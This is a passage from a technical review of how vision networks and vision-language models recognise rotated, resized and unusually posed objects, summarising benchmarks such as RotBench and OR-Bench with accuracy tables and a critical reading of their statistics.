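Alternatively, a network can learn where to look. Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026), in *FoAViS*, trained a network that takes several log-polar glimpses of an image, chooses the centre of each, and collects the features in a memory laid out like the image. It classified better than networks trained with random centres, even when those networks used the learned centres in testing, so the classifier and the choice of centres evidently adapt to each other. However, because the memory follows the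 image's axes, rotating the image also rotates the arrangement of features in the memory. The whole system therefore does not automatically tolerate rotation as each glimpse does.

Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, object to the log-polar grid itself, because it samples at different densities along the circles and across them. In the grid used for the ImageNet experiments, neighbouring points on a circle are about 1.8 times as far apart as neighbouring circles, which stretches the area that each filter covers. Their alternative adjusts the number of points on each circle until the two spacings match. The points then no longer form a rectangular grid, so each filter works on a point's nearest neighbours. Blauch and colleagues also keep every filter aligned with the vertical of the image, so that a filter for vertical edges detects them everywhere. Log-polar filters tolerate rotation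 because they turn with their position around the centre, so keeping them upright gives up the property that turned rotation into a shift.

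## Large pretrained models on unusual poses, sizes and rotated images

Log-polar input and the other remedies make up for training images that show objects in too few orientations and sizes. A large enough collection of photographs might already contain the missing views, such as overturned cars and chairs seen from below, and networks trained on it could then recognise objects in unusual views without any special design.

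A large pretrained model can do well at one task involving rotated images and badly at another, because the tasks have different requirements. Naming a rotated object requires only invariance to rotation, while reporting its angle requires features that change with the angle. To judge whether two images show the same object rotated, the model must ignore differences in orientation but detect differences in shape.

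Several of the tests also change the object's pose, its three-dimensional orientation relative to the camera. Pose changes are generally harder for a model to handle than rotations of a flat image.

### Seven million rendered images

For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) rendered over 7 million images from computer models of 2,700 objects, 50 in each of 54 classes. They varied pose, size, position, lighting colour and background, first separately and then in combination. Eleven pretrained models, including ResNet-50, vision transformers and CLIP, learned the classes from images with one standard value for each factor, such as an upright pose. The test used new objects from the same classes and changed one factor at a time.

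The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with new objects in the standard setting:

| Factor changed | Only the last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| *Accuracy in the standard setting* | *72.3%* | *82.7%* |

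Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that changes in position and lighting colour caused little trouble because ordinary augmentation can imitate both by shifting an image or its colours. Changes in pose are harder to imitate, because no simple operation on pixels can show the underside of a chair. Changes in size are also hard to imitate, because in these images the object grew or shrank while its background stayed the same.

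They conclude that retraining the whole network makes it less robust. The retrained network's accuracy did fall more when the pose changed, but it was still slightly higher on unusual poses, at about 33% compared with 30%, because it started 10 points higher.

More pretraining data helped only a little. Four of the architectures came in two versions, one pretrained on the usual 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and the other on a larger ImageNet collection of 14 million. With the whole network retrained, the larger collection reduced the average drop in accuracy by about 3 points each for pose and size. CLIP can also classify without retraining, by matching an image to captions such as "a photo of a chair". When the pose varied, its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 16.0% for a version trained on 400 million captioned images, and from 31.9% to 15.9% for one trained on 2 billion.

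### How many training objects had to vary

Ibrahim and colleagues then showed some of the training objects with many values of one factor and the others only in the standard setting. The detailed results for a vision transformer pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection, with all its weights retrained, show how much variation it needed. The accuracies are for new objects with that factor varied, in per cent:

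| Share of training objects that varied | Pose | Size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 66.4 | 81.7 |
| 5% | 39.8 | 42.6 | 45.8 |
| 25% | 61.4 | 67.7 | 71.8 |
| 50% | 68.4 | 70.6 | 75.5 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 76.1 | 81.9 |

Showing 5% of the objects in many positions lowered accuracy on shifted objects by 36 points, and accuracy recovered fully only when nearly all the objects varied in position. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning the network learned those few objects too specifically. For pose, varying half the objects was enough to produce most of the gain.

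They report that the gap between standard and varied images nearly closes for some factors at about this point. But a gap can also close because accuracy on standard images falls. This transformer scored 84.4% on upright objects when no objects varied in pose, and 70.7% when 95% did. These upright scores are also imprecise. In most of the detailed results, they differ by multiples of 1/54, which suggests one test image per class and a standard error of about 5 points.

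Training on varied poses of some classes did not help much with varied poses of others. When only half the classes varied in pose during training, accuracy on varied poses was on average 60 points lower for the other half. Within that half, only classes very similar to a varied one did noticeably better. This fits the digit experiment, in which a network trained on nine fully rotated classes did not learn to recognise the tenth at the orientation missing from its training images.

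### Larger collections and larger networks

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, compared 38 networks trained on about 1 million to 3.6 billion images. They rendered 17 objects, such as a tank and a park bench, and rotated each about one axis at a time. Accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower on rotated objects than on objects within 10 degrees of upright.

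Networks trained on the usual ImageNet collection did worst, those trained on the larger ImageNet collection did better, and the best were trained on hundreds of millions of images or more. An EfficientNet-L2 trained on 300 million images had the smallest drop, 14.5 points. Network size also mattered. A version with about a seventh as many parameters, trained on the same images, did no better than many networks trained on far less data.

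However, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of training on more data. The winning network was also trained on randomly rotated and slanted images. SWAG, a family of networks pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, was trained with only crops and flips and did not beat it. With only 17 objects, a few unusually easy or hard ones could also affect the ranking.

EfficientNet-L2 was very robust when the whole image was rotated, as the augmentation had done in training. It was less robust when only the object rotated in the image plane and the background stayed upright, and less robust still when the object rotated out of the plane. Weaker networks did better with an upright background than with a rotated one, apparently because they used the background to help identify the object.

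For out-of-plane rotation, accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees rather than 180. At 90 degrees a long object may point straight at the camera, while a vehicle rotated by 180 degrees about its vertical axis still has its wheels at the bottom and a similar outline.

Combining three-dimensional rotation with a change of size widened the range of drops to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted most of these results:

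```
P(correct, turned and resized)  =  P(correct, turned) × P(correct, resized)

for example:                       0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56
```

On photographs that people took while walking around real objects, accuracy was only 5.2 points lower on average than on ordinary test photographs, and four networks with very large training sets lost almost no accuracy. Few people photograph a bench from below, so unusual poses may be rarer in such collections.

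### People and networks on the same images

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) compared networks with people in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without a background, both upright and rotated. The task was to choose between two names for each object, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The 24 human participants saw each image for either 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise that interrupts visual processing. They later saw the same images again for as long as they wanted, and took 2 seconds on average. The study also tested five vision networks and seven vision-language models, most of which accept images and text and answer in text. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

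| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 94.1 | 62.5 |

With unlimited time, people lost no accuracy on unusual poses, while the vision networks lost more than 30 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to human accuracy, with 96.6%. The other three vision-language models scored between 45.8% and 84.0%. Claude 3 Opus scored lowest, but this does not clearly show that it recognised objects worse than chance, because the test counted any reply other than one of the two names as wrong.

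The choice of images made the networks look worse. Ollikka and colleagues used an EfficientNet to pick one pose of each object that it recognised and, where possible, one that it did not. As a result, 45 of the 96 rotated images had fooled a network, although only 14.5% of random poses do so. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on the others. Weighting these scores by how common such poses are gives

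```
0.855 × 80.0  +  0.145 × 54.2  =  76%
```

This is 9 points better than the published average, but still far below human accuracy.

At 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate as the vision networks. Signals in the brain also travel backwards from later visual areas to earlier ones, and the noise may interrupt this feedback. The five networks have no such feedback and perform the same number of steps on every image, however difficult.

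Similar accuracy does not mean similar mistakes, though. Ollikka and colleagues measured error consistency, which is how often two viewers are right or wrong on the same images beyond what their accuracies p₁ and p₂ would produce by chance:

```
expected agreement  =  p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)
consistency         =  (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

both 70% accurate, agreeing on 79% of images:
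expected     =  0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58
consistency  =  (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5
```

The networks' errors were much more consistent with one another than with people's errors. All the networks classified a stretcher as a matchstick, probably because of its thin legs, while most people recognised its overall shape even after a glimpse.

Nobody outside Google knows why the Gemini models did so well. They had both names available while processing the image, as people can, but so did the other chat models. Gemini's training data may also have included more unusual views.

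The kind of training data can matter. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested whether VGGT, a model that learned from several views of the same scene, could find the odd one out among images of objects seen from different angles. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9. DINOv2-Large, the single-image network that VGGT uses to process each picture, scored 28.5 by itself.

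### Recognising a rotated copy

In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (April 2026), Qiu, Meurer and colleagues tested flat rotation by showing six vision-language models pairs of images and asking, "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" In half the pairs the answer was yes. In the other half, the second image was a rotated version of a different picture.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure for this test because most of the models tended to answer no. A model that always answers no gets every false pair right and every true pair wrong, which gives 50% accuracy. This bias shows up as low recall (the share of true pairs the model accepts) and high specificity (the share of false pairs it rejects). Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) had 0% recall and 100% specificity on handwritten English letters.

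The table gives results for three larger models, all from 2025, in per cent:

| Images | GPT-5.2, recall | GPT-5.2, specificity | Gemini 2.5 Pro, recall | Qwen3-VL-30B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0 | 100 | 85.3 | 29.2 |
| Cartoons | 96.3 | 100 | 80.7 | 21.3 |
| Sketches | 84.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 | 5.7 |
| Handwritten characters, 50 scripts | 70.2 | 80.9 | 55.1 | 13.5 |
| Printed English letters | 53.4 | 95.1 | 78.6 | 31.6 |
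| Handwritten English letters | 39.1 | 96.6 | 37.0 | 12.0 |

The first three rows use quarter and half turns, and the others use rotations of 10 to 90 degrees. GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on photographs, which contain many cues besides shape, and did worse on sketches.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the models depend on recognising familiar content instead of comparing shapes. The results for letters do not fit this explanation well, because GPT-5.2 accepted fewer true pairs of English letters than of characters from 50 mostly unfamiliar scripts. This is partly because it accepted pairs of unfamiliar characters more readily overall, including false ones. Familiarity may even reduce accuracy, since an N turned by 90 degrees looks like a Z, and a model that names both letters before comparing them would reject the pair. In its written reasoning on familiar letters, Gemini 2.5 Pro did name them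 before comparing them.

Two worked examples in the prompt changed the results considerably. These are the scores for characters from the Malayalam script, in per cent:

| Prompt | GPT-5.2: recall | Specificity | Mean | Qwen3-VL-30B: recall | Specificity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 34.0 | 93.6 | 63.8 | 2.1 | 100 | 51.1 |
| Two example pairs | 85.1 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 72.3 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
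| Picture of a character at four angles | 97.9 | 72.3 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 23.4 | 55.3 |

The picture made Qwen3-VL-30B answer yes to nearly everything, so its higher recall is weak evidence of better shape comparison. The example pairs raised GPT-5.2's recall by 51 points and lowered its specificity by only 2. GPT-5.2 could evidently compare many of these shapes already, but failed to when given only the question. This weakens the paper's conclusion that such models lack a basic grasp of geometry, at least for GPT-5.2.

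In the size test, the second image showed the character at 10 to 90% of its original size. All six models were at least 95% accurate on English letters. On the 50 scripts, GPT-5.2 had 66.2% recall and 93.2% specificity. Some misses may come from lost detail, since a complicated character can become illegible at a tenth of its size. The prompt also told the models to ignore size and asked whether the characters were the same, so the size and rotation scores are not directly comparable.

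Naming the objects seemed easy by comparison. All six models correctly named between 94.5% and 100% of them in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. But they had only seven names to choose from and saw the unrotated image next to the rotated one, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they could name an object from a rotated image alone.

### Telling 90 degrees from 270

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, asked models how far a single photograph had been turned anticlockwise, with 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees as the options. The table gives accuracies on the 50 photographs that people also judged, in per cent. The last column adds the two sideways scores:

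| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | 90° + 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 196 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 | 100 |
| o3 (2025) | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025), step-by-step reasoning | 98 | 88 | 85 | 3 | 91 |

If a model detects that a photograph lies on its side but cannot distinguish 90 degrees from 270, and it answers 90 in a share g of cases, it scores g at 90 degrees and 1 − g at 270. The two scores then add up to 100%. For all four models the sum is 100% or less, so the scores give no evidence that the models could distinguish the two directions. GPT-4.1's 88% at 90 degrees only reflects a preference for that answer.

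Photographs contain enough information to tell how they have been rotated. The trained angle estimators described earlier had a typical error of about 1 degree, and people made almost no mistakes, although images that confused most of the human judges had already been removed. Extra training did not solve the problem for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. After training on 1,000 other photographs, it recognised about 80% of upside-down images, but whenever it improved at 90 degrees it got worse at 270, and vice versa.

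Voting helped more. The procedure turns the image by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asks the model about each copy and subtracts the extra turn from its answer. Take a photograph at 270 degrees and a model that calls everything sideways "90":

```
extra turn    true angle of copy    answer    answer − extra turn
0°            270°                  90°       90°
90°           0°                    0°        270°
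180°          90°                   90°       270°
270°          180°                  180°      270°
```

The correct angle wins by three votes to one, even though the model cannot distinguish left from right. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy at 270 degrees from 21% to 86%. The method needs four model calls per photograph and assumes that the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees.

Sideways images can also disrupt other spatial judgements. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes a vision-language model that estimates the orientation of objects. When the input image was turned by 90 or 270 degrees, the model's average error in the object's vertical axis was about 84 degrees. A model that always treated the top of the image as "up" would be off by 90 degrees.

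### Angle information that the answers do not use

A model may fail to report an angle because its features do not contain it, or because it makes poor use of them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, examined both possibilities in October 2026 with a benchmark called OR-Bench. It shows two photographs of an object on a turntable, so the rotation is about the object's own vertical axis. The accuracies, in per cent, include:

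| Question | GPT-5.4 (2026) | Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9 | 99.6 | 100 |
| By less than, exactly or more than 90°? | 40.3 | 37.0 | 93.3 |
| By a small, medium or large angle? | 53.1 | 40.7 | 88.9 |
| By which angle? (multiple choice) | 34.6 | 24.7 | 56.5 |

Guessing gives 33.3% in the two middle rows. The models therefore detected nearly every rotation but were poor at estimating its size. People also found exact angles hard, but they mostly confused neighbouring angles such as 30 and 45 degrees. Three open models gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees in at least 91.8% of their answers, and did the same when they received no images, so their preference for these angles evidently comes from text.

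To find out what the features contained, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a model's internal values. One kind of probe received the differences between the features of the two photographs, as computed by the vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images. The researchers tested each probe on objects that were not in its training data. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored about 98 for detecting a rotation, 28 to 30 for classifying it as small, medium or large, and 15 to 20 for identifying the exact angle.

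Other probes read the internal state from which the language model produces its answer. For small, medium or large angles, they beat the model's own answers by 17 to 19 points on the same scale, so the internal state contained information that was missing from the answers. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled rotations, while the models answered without such training, but the gap remained when the probes were trained on a different collection of images. Even the probes recovered little fine detail, so better use of the features would not be enough to recover exact angles.

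The researchers also used a small decoder to get a rough estimate of the rotation from unused information in the encoder's features, then added the estimate to the prompt as text. This raised the average score over all eight OR-Bench tasks by 7.9 to 12.6 points for three models, without changing their weights.

Other studies of vision encoders reached similar conclusions. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) reports that large encoders can solve these problems, but that their success depends on their architecture, training and the layer tested. *PoseBench* (2026) finds that encoders hold information about pose without being trained to, but that the amount varies between model families.

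Qiu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from weaker evidence. In the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the features of a character and its rotated copy were fairly similar, although the full model rejected nearly all such pairs. This evidence is weaker because high similarity helps only if different characters have less similar features.

Predicting the result of a rotation is harder still for these models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed nine open models images of short strings and asked what each string would read after a half turn, which turns "pun" into "und", for example. Most models read at least 89% of the strings correctly, and did equally well when shown the rotated versions. Without seeing the rotated version, the best model predicted it in only 6.1% of cases. The problem remained when typed text replaced the images, so it is not purely visual.

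### Results from mid-2026 and the newest models

People also make many mistakes on some rotation tasks. On the mental rotation task in the *Spatial-IQ* benchmark (July 2026), people scored 46.4% for 90-degree rotations, and models scored between 3.5% (a version of GLM) and 40.1% (a version of Claude). *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children, also found very low scores on mental rotation. Flat rotations were easier than three-dimensional ones for people but harder for the models.

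Newer models had overtaken GPT-5.4 by the time OR-Bench appeared, so the OR-Bench scores do not show what the best systems of autumn 2026 can do. Two broader tests from that autumn suggest that vision remained a relative weakness, though neither tests rotation separately. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) analysed 8,573 wrong answers that 24 models gave to visual puzzles and attributed 53% of them to errors of perception, which include mistakes about scale and about which way something faces.

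*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. RotBench had shown a similar limit a year earlier, when step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 41 to 53% on images rotated by 90 degrees but lowered it from 59 to 57% at 270 degrees.
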